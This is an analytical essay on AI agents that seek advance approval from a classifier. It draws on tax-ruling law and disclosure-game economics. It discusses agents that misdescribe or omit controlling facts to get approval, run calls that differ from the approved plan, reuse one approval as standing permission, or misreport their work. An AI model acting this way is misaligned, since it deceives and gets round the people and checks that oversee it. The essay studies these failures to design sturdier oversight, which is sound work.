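# The gap between the action an AI agent describes and the action it executes

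## Asking for a ruling before acting

An advance ruling is an authority's answer, given before an act, on how the rules apply to the facts the applicant has stated. The best-known examples come from tax law, where a company planning a merger can describe it in writing and ask how the tax office will treat it. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls its answer a letter ruling, which the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) defines as a written determination that interprets the tax laws and applies them to the taxpayer's specific facts. The taxpayer may ordinarily rely on the ruling, but other taxpayers may not, and it does not cover a similar transaction later in the year. When IRS staff later work out the tax due, they must check that the taxpayer accurately stated the controlling facts, which are those that could change the ruling if they were different, and carried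 out the transaction substantially as proposed. The IRS can withdraw a ruling that rested on a false account of the controlling facts.

An AI agent could ask for rulings in much the same way. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term AI agent for a system that plans and carries out its own interactions with an open-ended environment, for instance by phoning someone or shopping online. Many current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which produces text. Text can't send an e-mail or buy anything by itself, so the agent acts through tool calls, which are machine-readable requests made up of a tool's name and its arguments. To send an e-mail, the model might write a call with the name "send_email" and arguments giving the recipient, subject line, message and attachment. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, then passes the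 call to the mail program.

Before writing the call, the agent could describe its plan in a sentence or two to a classifier, meaning a model or institution that labels actions as permitted or forbidden, and go ahead only if the plan is permitted. Chan and colleagues discuss a related device, the oversight layer, which monitors an agent at work and lets a person or a trusted automated system reject an action. An agent seeking an advance ruling, unlike one under an oversight layer, decides when its actions are checked and writes the account of the facts on which the ruling depends.

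### Why an agent would need to ask

Nobody can write instructions that settle every question in advance. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent with $100,000 and the instruction to turn it into a million dollars by selling goods online. The agent would have to design a product, set prices, choose suppliers, deal with regulators, and perhaps hire people, and its owner cannot foresee all the choices involved. When a contract between humans doesn't cover a situation, the parties fall back on law and custom, but those have gaps and conflicts of their own.

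The agent could try to learn the local norms by watching others, but current models do this badly. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a simulated community in which invented norms governed access to a debate, so the models could not rely on anything memorised in training. The agents copied other members' meaningless habits along with the rules the community enforced, and continued to do so when the experimenters penalised the copying. *NormGym* (2026), a testbed for the same skill, reports that training agents to predict which actions were permissible made them somewhat better at following unfamiliar norms but did little for their ability to learn from what others did. There is therefore a fair case for letting the agent ask somebody who knows the norms.

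### Model Specification Institutions

Deciding whom to ask is harder, and the essay's answer draws on an older theory of legal order. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) try to explain how a group can enforce rules without a central power to punish offenders. Ordinary members have to do it, for instance by refusing to trade with a cheat, and this works only if they all shun the same people. A classification institution makes that possible by giving the group one shared scheme of what is punishable. It need not punish anyone itself.

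Courts and legislatures decide what behaviour is acceptable for people, but an agent that makes many small decisions a day cannot wait for a court. Hadfield and colleagues therefore propose Model Specification Institutions, in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or digital juries would write and maintain a document defining acceptable behaviour. Their members would come from democratic selection procedures and not from the AI developers. The institution would use the document to produce datasets of examples and reward models, which score an agent's behaviour during training. It would also provide or support an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. The API would resemble an advance ruling because it would return classification judgments while the agent is at work.

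In the essay's commercial example, a retailers' trade association sets up such an institution, whose document commits members to keep their agents from bowing to political pressure when choosing suppliers. An agent buying for one of these retailers then reads a message from a local official urging the retailer to drop a supplier. If the official objects because the supplier opposed their re-election, the document's general wording may be enough to settle the matter. If the official alleges unfair labour practices, the agent needs to know whether anyone has legally established this and whether the labour rules are themselves in dispute. In such cases, the API could refer the question to a human jury, or to a model that predicts how such a jury would decide and whose predictions the institution regularly grounds in real cases.

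A classifier also needs more answers than yes and no. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, gives models four options for a proposed action: carry it out, ask for authorisation, request missing information, or refuse. Similarly, the IRS can ask an applicant for more information before it rules.

*Normative Modules* (2024) gave one part of the scheme an early trial. It put LLM agents into a fruit-harvesting game in which institutions approved or disapproved of ways of harvesting. Agents with an added component for reasoning about norms worked out faster which institution the other players followed, and were better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed. These results are evidence about whether an agent can find the right authority. Hadfield and colleagues say little about the separate problem of whether the agent will give that authority the right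 facts.

They write a classification scheme as a function C: S × A → {0, 1}, which takes a state of the world s and an action a and labels the action permissible or impermissible. An API that answers an agent's question instead receives a description d, which the agent wrote, and returns a ruling R(d). The ruling is right only if R(d) = C(s, a), where a is the action the agent actually goes on to take and s is the state of the world at that moment. The central difficulty with asking first is that nothing in the process ensures that the call the agent executes matches the description it submitted.

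### From intention to effect

An agent that asks first forms an intention, describes the action, receives a ruling and then makes a tool call, which has an effect on the world. A mismatch can arise at each step.

When an agent asks for a ruling, any description shorter than its plan leaves something out, and the agent chooses what. The agent may also be wrong about its own situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines systems in which a planner sets sub-goals and an actor carries them out. Even when the same model filled both roles, the two often disagreed about the current state of the task. The mismatch rate was 26.5% for Anthropic's Opus-5 and 41.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Supplying the state as structured text instead of screenshots lowered the rates to 9.6% and 2.5%. Among the cases in which the actor followed every sub-goal, 82.9% still contained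 at least one disagreement. If a planner like this wrote the request for a ruling, it could unintentionally describe a situation that the actor never encounters.

The ruling depends on how the classifier reads the agent's description, so the classifier may approve something other than what the agent meant. For example, "names removed" can mean that someone deleted the column headed "name", or that no reader could work out who the customers are.

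After the ruling, the agent still has to write the call, and that call may differ from the one it announced. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of how models use tools, classifies these mismatches. The agent may call another tool, call the announced tool with different parameters, never make the call, or make a call it did not announce. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents failing the people who had delegated work to them. In 11.5% of the reports, the agent had strayed from the expected course, for instance from a plan it had agreed with the user. One user complained that after they approved the plan, the agent quietly did something else. The 11.5% is a share of complaints, not the rate at which agents stray. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met,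 the answers did not correlate with the Reddit ranking.

A tool call that matches the agent's description can still be altered before a program executes it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, traced shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use to run software, through five stages of packing and unpacking between the model and the target program. Any stage can alter the text. For example, a command to print the word "test" can lose its quotation marks and become a command to print a variable called test. The main corpus was 47,828 commands that developers' agents had run on Windows machines. The Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of commands carrying code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. These faults come from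 the software between the model and the program, and rates will differ in other setups, but an approver who reads the exact call still has not seen what will run.

A more ordinary cause is that a call usually names a file or a mailing list without spelling out its contents, which can change while the name stays the same.

### The customer file

Suppose a company's agent handles routine correspondence, and a contractor needs sales data. The agent asks the classifier whether it may send the contractor a customer file "with names removed", and the classifier approves. The agent then calls its e-mail tool with the contractor's address and an attachment called customers.csv.

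Suppose an agent asks a classifier to approve sending a customer file. The agent has deleted the column of names, but the file still has a column of email addresses, which the request did not mention. Many of the addresses contain the customer's name, and most can be traced to a single person. The agent's description is accurate but omits the addresses, and a classifier with that information might well have rejected the request. Comparing the tool call with the description would not reveal the omission, because the file and the recipient are the ones the agent described, so someone would have to open the file to find it.

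*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets out a standard that would have caught this. It concerns agents and their users, but it also carries over to classifiers. An action is licensed only if each claim it rests on meets one of three conditions: the agent has observed that the claim is true, the user has already settled it in the action's favour, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. Sending the customer file rests on the claim that nothing left in it identifies a customer. The agent could have checked this by reading the column headings, or asked. Telling someone afterwards would not help much, because the contractor would already have the file.

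Now suppose that the file is clean, but the recipient changes. After the ruling, the contractor writes that a subcontractor will do the analysis, and the agent puts the subcontractor's address into the call. The agent's description was accurate when it wrote it. Only one argument of the tool call has changed, and a program could detect the change if the ruling recorded an address. If the ruling recorded only "a contractor", the subcontractor may fit that description too. Whether the approval still holds then depends on why the classifier gave it. The reason may have been a confidentiality agreement that the company has with the contractor but not with the subcontractor.

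The agent may also keep the recipient the same but treat the approval as standing permission and send the file every morning. It asked about sending a file, and the classifier may have approved only a single sending. The IRS does issue rulings on a continuing series of actions, but the protection lasts only while the controlling facts stay the same. Suppose a colleague adds dates of birth to the customer database a few weeks later. The daily file now includes them, though the tool call is identical to the one on the first day. A check on the tool's name and arguments would let the call through, so the check has to cover the file's contents, using either a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the data) or a monitor that inspects each attachment before it leaves.

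### Deliberate, careless or overtaken by events

The agent could have left the file's e-mail addresses out of its request for two reasons. One is deliberate misdescription, in which the agent noticed the addresses but omitted them because mentioning them might have got the request denied. The other is careless summary, in which the agent never looked past the column of names, or looked but lost the detail when it summarized a long plan in one sentence. The classifier receives the same sentence in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a log of whether the agent opened the file. Users face the same problem after the fact. In one report that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, an agent had given a false account of its work on 15 files, one of which it had not updated. The report alone does not show whether the agent had any record of the omission.

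The new column of birth dates was added after the ruling, so the agent's description was accurate and complete on the day of the ruling. The switch of recipient also looks like a later change, but the agent may have meant all along to write to the subcontractor and named the contractor only to get approval. The key fact is when the agent first had the subcontractor's address.

Carelessness, deliberate misdescription and later changes need different remedies. A form with fixed fields for the columns, recipient and frequency helps against carelessness because it leaves less room for summary than a free sentence. The IRS publishes a checklist so that applicants can see whether their request is complete. A form does little against an agent that fills it in falsely, and for human applicants the IRS adds a threat by requiring a statement under penalties of perjury with any additional information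 they send. Hadfield and colleagues distinguish a competent agent, which foresees sanctions and avoids them, from a compliant one, which keeps to the community's classifications even when a violation would probably go unpunished. One would expect deliberate misdescription from an agent that is competent but not compliant. Neither the checklist nor the threat is enough when the facts change after a truthful request. The agent has to ask again when a controlling fact changes, so it, or a program watching the file, has to notice when a column is added.

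## Laws and court cases on misdescribed facts

Tax and customs authorities have issued advance rulings for many decades, and they have had to decide what happens when the facts differ from those in the request. The IRS's rules for this are in Rev. Proc. 2026-1, the 2026 edition of its procedure for letter rulings. Section 11.05 covers all three mismatches in the customer-file example.

### When the IRS takes back a ruling

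Under section 11.05, the IRS revokes or modifies a ruling retroactively if the applicant misstated or omitted a controlling fact. The applicant then loses the ruling's protection for past years as well as future ones. Under the same rule, the agent that left the e-mail addresses out of its request would lose its approval if including them would have changed the answer. This would apply even if the agent never noticed the column, because section 11.05 makes no exception for unknowing omissions.

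The IRS does the same if the facts at the time of the transaction differ materially from the controlling facts behind the ruling. In this case the applicant may have told the truth, as the agent did when it named the contractor before the subcontractor took over. The change of recipient is material if the classifier approved the action because of the contractor's confidentiality agreement.

Section 11.05 also covers a continuing action during which the controlling facts change, such as when the daily customer file starts to include dates of birth. Withdrawing approval for the earlier mornings too would be harsh, and the IRS's parallel rules for charities avoid that result. Ezel's *Homebuyer program denied relief from retroactive revocation*, a legal research site's transcription of a 2015 IRS memorandum, includes the rule that when a charity changes how it operates, revocation ordinarily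 takes effect on the date of the change.

Applicants have much more protection when the facts they gave were correct and the IRS misread the law or changed its mind. Under section 11.06, the IRS generally does not revoke such a ruling retroactively if the applicable law has not changed, the ruling concerned a proposed transaction, and the taxpayer relied on it in good faith and would be harmed by a retroactive change. A taxpayer who completed the transaction before receiving the ruling is not protected, because they could not have relied on it.

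Roughly, the applicant bears the risk of wrong facts, and the IRS bears the risk of misreading the law. Under the same principle, if an agent had described every column of the file and the classifier had wrongly approved e-mailing it, the classifier's operator could correct the answer for future e-mails without holding this one against the agent.

### What an applicant has to disclose

Because a ruling depends heavily on the applicant's account of the facts, the IRS requires a detailed one. A request must contain all facts relating to the transaction, including the business reasons for it, with true copies of the contracts and other relevant documents. Any material fact in those documents must also appear in the applicant's own analysis. An agent that attached a forty-page plan and summarised it in one sentence would fail this requirement if the e-mail addresses appeared only on page 31.

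The IRS allows a "two-part request," in which the applicant supplies the complete facts and then a short statement of those it believes are controlling. The IRS may rule on the short statement, but it reserves the right to rule on a fuller one or ask for more information. This format would suit an AI agent quite well, because the classifier could read the summary first and still check it against the whole plan.

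The applicant and its representatives must also disclose, as far as they know, whether the applicant has asked about the same or a similar issue before, even if it withdrew the request. When the IRS is about to rule against an applicant, it offers the chance to withdraw. If the applicant withdraws, the IRS generally tells the officials who would examine its tax return, unless the applicant states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction or the IRS had not yet formed an adverse opinion. The IRS also refuses to rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans, so an applicant cannot submit several versions of a deal to see which one passes, as an AI agent with unrestricted access to a classifier could.

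Finally, the taxpayer must personally sign a declaration, under penalties of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant facts. The declaration covers both the original request and later additions, and a lawyer cannot sign it instead. For a company, the signer must be an officer who knows the facts first-hand and whose job is not limited to obtaining rulings.

*IRS Declines to Limit Retroactive Effect of Organization's Revocation* (Bond Case Briefs, 2013) describes a credit counselling organisation that the IRS at first refused to exempt from tax, partly because of its close connection to a for-profit company that the organisation's president owned. The IRS approved the exemption after the organisation said it would teach the public about managing money and provide credit counselling. Examiners later found that, six years after the approval, the organisation had contracted with the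 same company and was operating as a business. The IRS knew about the company when it granted the exemption, but it had only the organisation's own account of what it would do.

### Whether honest mistakes count

In 1970 the US Tax Court decided a case about a social club, the Colombo Club, that had misdescribed who used its facilities (the opinion is on Counsel Stack). When the club applied for tax exemption in 1958, the form asked whether it let non-members other than genuine guests use its facilities. The club answered no, but it earned a substantial part of its income by renting its rooms to outsiders and had advertised for their business. The IRS granted the exemption in 1959 and revoked it retroactively in 1965, which left the club liable for tax from 1954 to 1964.

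The club argued that it had understood "guest" to include anyone a member sponsored, and cited a dictionary that extended the word to paying hotel patrons. The court found that definition no help on a form about a private club, and upheld the revocation. It did not need to decide whether the club had lied. It reasoned that limiting the revocation to future years would let the club profit from misreading the law or misrepresenting the facts, and it treated either as sufficient reason not to limit it.

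The club also argued that the IRS had known about its activities. Somebody had suggested to an IRS agent in 1956 that these might go beyond those of an exempt organisation, and the court conceded that the IRS should perhaps have been more inquisitive. But it held that the IRS was entitled to rely on the application. The word "guest", like "names removed" in the customer-file example, could mean different things to the applicant and the authority, and the applicant bore the consequences.

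Under European Union customs law, an importer can ask a national customs authority how the tariff classifies a product. The authority's answer, called binding tariff information, generally holds throughout the EU for three years. Article 34 of the Union Customs Code, *Management of decisions relating to binding information*, requires the authorities to annul an answer based on inaccurate or incomplete information from the applicant. The article sets no condition about what the applicant knew, and it doesn't expressly require the error to have affected the classification. The annulment applies from the answer's start date, according to the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)*, so the importer can't rely on the answer even for goods it has already brought in.

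An importer whose information was accurate is treated more leniently. If the EU's Court of Justice interprets the tariff differently, for instance, customs revokes its tariff ruling from the date the judgment's operative part is published. The importer can then apply to keep using the ruling for up to six months for binding contracts it had already made based on it. Article 34 offers no such grace period after an annulment.

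The Commission also asks applicants to send images or samples of the goods if possible. A sample lets the customs officer examine the goods directly instead of relying on the description. An agent could similarly submit the customer file with its request.

India's rule puts more weight on how the applicant behaved. The Income-tax Act, 2025, replaced the 1961 Act from April 1, 2026 (Sharma, *Income Tax Act, 2025 notified in Official Gazette for General Information*, 2025). Its section 386 allows the Board for Advance Rulings to declare a ruling void from the beginning if the applicant obtained it by fraud or misrepresentation (Income Tax Department, *Advance ruling to be void in certain circumstances*, 2026). The tax law then applies as if the Board had never ruled. Time spent under the void ruling does not count toward the tax office's deadlines, apparently so that the office does not run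 out of time to collect.

ICAI's *Advance ruling to be void in certain circumstances* reproduces the old section 245T, which was almost identical to section 386 but referred to misrepresentation "of facts". Fraud requires intent, but misrepresentation may not, since lawyers sometimes use the word for an honest false statement and section 386 does not define it. Silently omitting a column also fits the Indian wording less clearly than the American rule, which expressly names omissions.

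The IRS also offers closing agreements, which are harder to undo and permanently settle a particular issue between the IRS and a taxpayer. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Rulings and determinations letters*, a closing agreement is final unless someone shows fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact, so the IRS can't reopen it just because it later changes its mind.

### The British cases

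In Britain, where tax rulings are called clearances, judges developed the rule on informal clearances. The standard formulation comes from the 1989 case *MFK Underwriting*, in which Lord Justice Bingham said that a taxpayer seeking an assurance should have put "all his cards face upwards on the table". The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), still quotes that phrase in its staff manual. HMRC's guidance *ONSCG3100* lets applicants send a summary instead of a large volume of documents, but makes them responsible for making sure the information is correct and complete.

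The leading case on a failure to do so is *Matrix Securities*. In 1993, Matrix was raising £95 million from investors for a half-finished property development in London's Docklands, where tax law gave generous allowances for industrial buildings. Estates Gazette gives the sequence of events. Matrix described the scheme to a local tax inspector in a letter of July 15, and he faxed back his clearance on July 27. Matrix exchanged contracts for the building on September 17. On October 8, a specialist division of the Revenue withdrew the clearance, writing that the inspector had been wrong. By then, subscribers had put in half the necessary money.

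Matrix asked the courts to hold the Revenue to its informal clearance and lost at every level. The High Court found that Matrix had not told the inspector about elements of the scheme that might have concerned the specialist division. The Court of Appeal held that a taxpayer can rely on an informal clearance only if the application clearly stated the critical issues or they were too obvious to need stating. In the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Browne-Wilkinson explained that going back on a clearance can be an abuse of power, but not when the Revenue gave it without knowing relevant circumstances that the taxpayer should have disclosed.

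The case did not require proof of dishonesty. *The Revenue Giveth—The Revenue Taketh Away* (1994), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, notes that neither the Revenue nor any of the nine judges who heard the case suggested bad faith by Matrix or its advisers. The inspector had plainly made mistakes too. Lord Griffiths said, in extracts in *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex Parte Matrix Securities Ltd*, that a careful reading of the letter would have shown the inspector either that this was a tax avoidance scheme or that he should pass it to specialists.

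Lord Griffiths would have let the Revenue withdraw the clearance even if Matrix had disclosed everything, because the Revenue caught the mistake before members of the public had put money into the scheme. Holding the Revenue to the clearance would have cost some £38 million in tax. But he thought fairness would then require the Revenue to repay what a fully candid applicant had spent in reliance on the clearance. The court did not have to decide that point. His view suggests a useful middle course for an approver that discovers its own error after work has begun, which is to stop the action but reimburse the applicant for what it spent relying on the approval.

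Matrix may also have asked the wrong person. The summary of issues in the House of Lords' *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex p Matrix Securities Ltd* (1994) refers to an earlier letter in which the Revenue's head office indicated that local assurances would not be binding. An agent that can choose between several classifiers would raise the same question of whether it consulted the right one.

The courts still apply the disclosure rule. In 2009 a company that trained airline cadets asked HMRC, the UK tax authority, for a clearance on how value added tax (VAT) applied to its programme, which the cadets paid for through a bond. The company obtained the clearance, but its application did not mention that in many cases the money would come through salary sacrifice, in which an employee gives up pay in return for a benefit. Taxation's *Clearance application must be full frank* reports that HMRC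 would not have given the clearance had it known. HMRC withdrew it, and in 2023 the High Court dismissed the company's challenge to the withdrawal. Tax Journal's *R (oao Airline Placement Ltd) v HMRC* reports that the request had been materially inaccurate and misleading, so the company could not legitimately expect HMRC to stand by its answer. Losing the clearance did not in itself make the company's tax treatment wrong, and how much VAT was due remained a question for a tax tribunal.

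### Two charities, one day apart

The value of full disclosure is easiest to see in two IRS memoranda dated January 28 and 29, 2015. Each concerned an organisation that had lost its tax exemption as a charity because it was really running a business. The only open question was how far back the loss should apply. Such memoranda apply the rules to one taxpayer and do not set precedents, but they show the reasoning clearly.

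The organisation in the January 29 memorandum had told the IRS that it would help people on low or moderate incomes to buy homes. According to Ezel's transcription, examiners found that it gave down payment money to anyone in the country who could get a mortgage. The seller then paid the organisation back the same amount, plus a fee. Its application form for buyers did not ask about income, and fees from sellers made up 99% of its revenue.

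The organisation replied that it had enclosed a brochure with its original application stating that there would be no limits on income or location. The IRS found no brochure in its official file. It also found that the programme guidelines the organisation now produced differed from the version in the file. The IRS refused relief, and the revocation ran from the first day of the period under examination.

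The other organisation financed early payments to people who were waiting for money from state programmes. It paid a company owned solely by its founder to run its operations, and the IRS concluded that this arrangement improperly benefited the founder. But the organisation had disclosed the contract, the payments and the founder's ownership when it applied. Ezel's *Exempt-status revocation applies only from the proposed-revocation notice* reproduces the IRS's finding that the organisation had operated exactly as described. The revocation therefore ran only from the date the IRS gave notice of it.

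The examiners conceded that the organisation had disclosed the founder's role, but argued that the application implied an exclusive right, granted by a state, to acquire people's claims. The memorandum rejects this argument because the application implied no such right, and cites *Lesavoy Foundation*, a 1956 case in which a charitable foundation had bought a cotton mill and reported the purchase on its annual return. The appeals court held that the IRS had abused its discretion by revoking the foundation's exemption retroactively, since the foundation had hidden nothing.

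So an applicant that discloses an objectionable plan may be safer than one that conceals a milder plan. If the authority approves the disclosed plan anyway, the mistake is the authority's own. The home-buying case also depended on who kept the record. If the IRS had relied on the applicant's copy of the application, the brochure would have been in it.

### How to tell whether a fact was material

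Most of these rules apply only to facts that matter, and the usual test is whether the authority would have given the same answer if it had known them. The Tax Court noted that there was no evidence that the IRS would have exempted the Colombo Club if it had been fully informed. HMRC's position on the airline cadets was that it would have refused. In the notation used earlier, if an agent submits a description d that omits a fact f, the fact is controlling when R(d + f) ≠ R(d), where d + f is the description with f added.

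This test is awkward to apply to a human authority, which has to say, in the middle of a dispute and with money at stake, what it would have done years ago. It is much easier to apply to a software classifier, because somebody can submit the fuller description and see whether the answer changes. For the customer file, this would mean resubmitting the request with the words "the file also contains e-mail addresses" added.

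The test can miss omitted facts that matter only together if the investigator adds them one at a time. A classifier might pass a file with postcodes and a file with dates of birth, while a file with both could let a reader work out who many of the customers are. It is therefore better to add all the omitted facts at once as well. A classifier built on a language model may also answer differently when it sees the same request twice, or the same facts in other words, so the investigator would have to repeat both versions of the request several times before attributing the change to the missing fact. The classifier must be the same version that gave the original ruling, since a newer one might refuse both versions of the request.

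None of this helps the agent much when it writes the request, because it has to guess which facts will affect the classifier's decision. The IRS requires applicants to give all the facts and sorts them itself. Reading them all takes time, which is one reason both applicants and authorities are drawn to narrower questions.

### Rulings on part of a plan

An agent can mislead a classifier even when it fully describes each step. Suppose it asks to send a contractor a sales file in which customer numbers replace the names, and the classifier approves. The next day it asks to send the same contractor a list that matches customer numbers to names, for use in a mailing. Each request could be reasonable alone, but together they let the contractor link names to sales, which replacing the names was supposed to prevent.

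The IRS ordinarily avoids this by declining to rule on only part of an integrated transaction. Its older regulation, which eCFR reproduces, requires an applicant who asks about one step to submit the facts of the entire transaction. But ruling on an entire transaction is slow, and in 2009 the IRS began a pilot programme that allowed partial rulings for certain corporate transactions. In 2013 it moved to ruling only on significant issues in such deals, and it ended that practice in 2024. After taxpayers and their advisers complained about the speed and scope of rulings, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) brought back rulings on significant issues for requests made after May 5, 2026.

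The revived programme covers mergers, spin-offs and similar corporate deals. The applicant must ask a legal question whose answer is in doubt, and state it as narrowly as possible. It must also describe the whole transaction, so that the IRS can see where the question fits. If it wants a ruling on the tax treatment of one part of the deal, it must state what it believes the tax consequences of the whole deal would be if the IRS gave the answer it wants. The IRS may also rule on other issues, including against the applicant. In its letter, the IRS will state that it expresses no opinion on the overall tax consequences or on any step the ruling does not specifically address.

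Some deals depend on an issue that the IRS refuses to rule on. The applicant then gives its own view of that issue, and the IRS states in its letter that it has not considered the issue. The IRS's answer is therefore conditional on the applicant being right about it.

A classifier could also give conditional answers. It might approve the sales file on the assumption that the contractor can't match customer numbers to names, and record that it had not checked this. But an interface that returns only 1 for permitted or 0 for forbidden can't convey the assumption. The agent, or the software that later reads the approval, would receive only the 1, and nobody would know that the second file had undermined the approval.

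### A classifier without inspectors

All these bodies have legal authority, but the kind of classifier that Hadfield and colleagues propose might not. Its approvals may be less like a letter ruling than like tax officials' informal remarks. The IRS is not bound by an opinion its staff express while handling a request, and the applicant cannot use that opinion to escape a retroactive revocation. The European Commission also warns importers that general advice customs gives them before they apply is not binding.

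The lack of legal force matters because revocation works by taking away a benefit. A letter ruling protects a taxpayer from a later bill, so losing it can be expensive. If a classifier's approval only lets the e-mail go out, cancelling it afterwards takes nothing from the agent and doesn't help the customers, whose details the contractor already has. Tax is unusual because the authority can often correct the mistake years later by collecting the money. For revocation to have an effect, somebody would have to attach a benefit to a valid approval. The retailers' trade association in the earlier example could agree to defend any member whose agent had acted on a properly described request, and refuse if the agent had left out a controlling fact. This leaves open whether the threat of losing that benefit would change an agent's behaviour.

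Somebody also has to discover the misdescription. Tax authorities employ examiners for this, and the IRS sends a copy of each ruling to the office that would examine the taxpayer. A taxpayer who has a ruling on a completed transaction before filing the relevant return must attach the ruling, or give its date and control number when filing electronically. Discovery can still take years. The Colombo Club applied for its exemption in 1958 and lost it in 1965. These cases can't show how often applicants misdescribe their plans, because undiscovered misdescriptions never become cases. No tax office can check a merger against its ruling before the merger happens. A program could check each of an AI agent's tool calls against its approval before the call runs, but that check alone would still miss the undisclosed column.

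The signed declaration is harder to apply to AI agents. Nobody can prosecute a language model for perjury, so a person at the company would have to sign. The IRS wants a signatory with personal knowledge of the facts, and no manager knows the facts behind thousands of requests a day. The company could accept responsibility for whatever its agent submits, but this would be closer to an employer's liability for its staff than to an oath about particular facts.

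A classifier's operator can adopt other parts of the law without a statute. It can keep its own copy of every request, which is what defeated the story about the brochure. It can require the agent to list its earlier requests on the same subject, and check the list against its own records. It can also adopt the EU's rule and treat an approval as void whenever the description was inaccurate or incomplete, so it would not have to work out whether a model meant to deceive. The rule is hard on an importer who made an innocent mistake and now owes years of duty, but an agent that has not yet sent the file may only have to describe it properly and ask again.

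## When selective description pays

If the only penalty for an incomplete request is having to ask again, an agent may gain by leaving something out the first time. Economists study this kind of choice with disclosure games, in which a sender knows some facts and a receiver makes a decision after seeing only what the sender reports. Here the agent is the sender, the classifier is the receiver, and the agent does better if the classifier approves. The comparison works even if the agent doesn't want approval as a person would, as long as training that rewarded finishing tasks has made it tend to write descriptions that get approved.

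### Why silence can give the agent away

According to the early models, leaving things out shouldn't work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number, or say "at least six", but can't exaggerate, because the buyer can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and got a better price. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so states the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the fullest boxes speak up, which makes silence look worse for the next fullest, and so on down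 to the empty ones.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. Write x for the data, r(x) for the salesman's report and θ for the product's quality. The salesman could always have revealed everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality:

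E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so across all possible data, the buyer's average opinion of the product is the same as it would be if the salesman showed everything. Since the buyer's opinion is never lower than the full data would have made it, it can never be higher either.

Suppose an agent asks to send a customer file "with names removed" and doesn't describe the other columns. A classifier that reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would assume that those columns identify the customers, and refuse. An agent whose file had no identifying columns would list every column to avoid the refusal, and an agent whose file included e-mail addresses would gain nothing by leaving them out of its description.

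The result needs strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom's buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom leaves to future work the case where the buyer can't verify what data the salesman has.

Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer isn't fooled, because he discounts what he hears, but he learns less than he could. A classifier that accepts only a one-sentence description is in much the same position, but it would be fooled if it treated the sentence as a fair sample of the plan.

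### When the agent might not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One explanation economists took from the paper is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

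Some invented numbers show how this could work for the customer file. Suppose agents make 100 requests to send files, and 10 of the files contain columns that identify customers. If every agent has checked its file, the 90 with clean files say so, and the classifier can infer that the other 10 files all identify customers. Now suppose only half of the agents in each group have checked. The 45 that found a clean file say so. The other 55 requests don't mention whether the file is clean, and they include all 10 bad files, so each has an 18% chance of being bad. A classifier that tolerates a 20% risk would approve all 55, including five from agents that saw the identifying columns and didn't mention them.

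If 90% of the agents had looked, only 19 requests would be silent, and 10 of those would be bad. The risk would be 53%, and the classifier would refuse. An operator can make silence stronger evidence of a bad request by getting agents to look before they ask. Looking at a file takes a fraction of a second. This works less well for facts an agent can't easily check, such as whether the contractor plans to pass the work on to someone else.

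Some senders in this position do disclose their evidence. Gao and Lu (2024) model an investor who may find evidence about a company, trades in its shares, and then decides what to publish before closing the trade. The investor always publishes the initial evidence, even though the market can't tell whether there was any. This is plausibly because the investor can profit from bad news as well as good, by betting that the price will fall. An agent asking for permission can't profit from bad news in this way, because it benefits only if permission is granted.

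### Classifiers that withholding can't fool

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats the same difficulty as a machine learning problem. Its leading example is US college admissions, where applicants can submit scores from either or both of two tests. When an applicant submits one score, the college can't tell whether they took only that test or took both and hid the worse score.

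Suppose the college wants to accept people who took only the second test and did well, but reject those who did well on the second and badly on the first. It can't do both, because the people it wants to reject would hide their first score. With the probabilities in the example, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both groups, which means rejecting some good applicants because weaker ones could imitate them.

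Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume that applicants know the classifier f, prefer the label 1 (accept) to 0 (reject), and can drop facts but not alter them. They call a classifier truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some facts removed.

No applicant can then gain by withholding facts. Every classifier of this kind is also provably equivalent to a group of simpler classifiers that accepts an applicant if any member does. Each member requires a particular set of facts, rejects anyone who omits one, and ignores everything else.

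For the customer file, one member of the panel might approve any file whose complete list of columns includes nothing that identifies a person. Another might approve any file going to a recipient with a confidentiality agreement. An agent that didn't disclose the columns could get approval only from the second member, who ignores them.

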